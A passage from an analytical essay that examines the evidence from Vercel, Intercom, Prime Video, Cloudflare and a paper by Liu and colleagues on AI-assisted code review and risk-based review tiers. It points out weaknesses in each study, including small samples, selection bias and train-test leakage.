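Liu and colleagues don't report how many changes this involved, but nearly all the percentages in their paper are whole multiples of 1/26, so there were probably only 26. With 26 changes, the 95% interval for the main result runs from about 35% to 71%. The test is also easy to pass when a change has only two hunks, because the method then highlights both. Liu and colleagues compared their highlights with no highlights. Highlighting the two largest hunks would have been a fairer comparison, and might have done nearly as well as their method.

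Of 55 responses from developers about the highlights, 48 were negative, though annoyed people are more likely to respond. Developers complained about highlights on test files, automatically generated code and boilerplate. Attention is also ambiguous, because a highlighted line may have lowered the model's estimate of the change's risk.

### Records from other companies

Vercel, a web hosting company, has published a smaller record with a better comparison group. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a system in which a language model labels each change as high or low risk, and engineers can merge low-risk ones without review. Engineers merged 671 low-risk changes this way and reverted none. They asked for a review of another 513 and later reverted two of those.

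Both groups had the same low-risk label, which reduces the selection problem. But the engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and probably picked the ones they were less sure about. Two reverts are also too few to show a difference, since both would fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time.

Vercel decided beforehand when to stop the experiment, which is good practice. One condition for stopping was a revert rate of 5.1%, three times the normal rate for all changes. That limit was loose for low-risk changes, because their revert rate would have had to reach 13 times that of the reviewed group. Vercel also found that reviewers reached large high-risk changes in 9 hours instead of 24.7, which is the main benefit that supporters of tiers hope for.

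Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that an agent approves 19% of changes at the company, which makes customer service software. Engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to the company's server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates mainly compare who wrote the code, although Intercom presents them as support for automatic approval. Agents were involved in over 93% of changes but approved only 19%, so people must have reviewed most AI-written changes too. The few changes people still write themselves may also be the difficult ones, and the approval agent refuses large changes.

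*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk score built at Amazon's Prime Video for use during live sports broadcasts. The score would flag changes for human review but would never exempt any change from review. On 2,980 past changes, of which 149 had caused incidents, the best model caught 79% of the harmful ones, and 93% of its flags were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when simply asked to judge each change, caught about as many harmful ones, but only 16% of its flags were correct.

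The 93% probably overstates how well the score would work in use. The researchers divided the changes into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine, so it could learn from changes made later than the ones it was tested on. Meta's test used only changes made after those in the training data, which is closer to real conditions.

Most teams have too few incidents to train a risk score. At Meta's rate of two incidents per thousand changes, a team that makes 200 changes a month would have about five incidents a year and would need 400 years to collect as many examples as Meta used. Such a team could use fixed rules instead. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that assigns two AI agents to a change of up to 10 lines, four to a change of up to 100 lines, and at least seven to any change that is larger or touches security-related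 files.

Such rules are easy to understand and test, but size is an uncertain guide to risk. The number of changed lines was one of the stronger predictors at Meta, while measures of size were the weakest group of predictors at Prime Video, where code complexity predicted risk better. For the shop, the rule about sensitive files is probably more valuable. A one-line edit to the refund limit should get a full review, and a list of the files that handle money would ensure that without training data.
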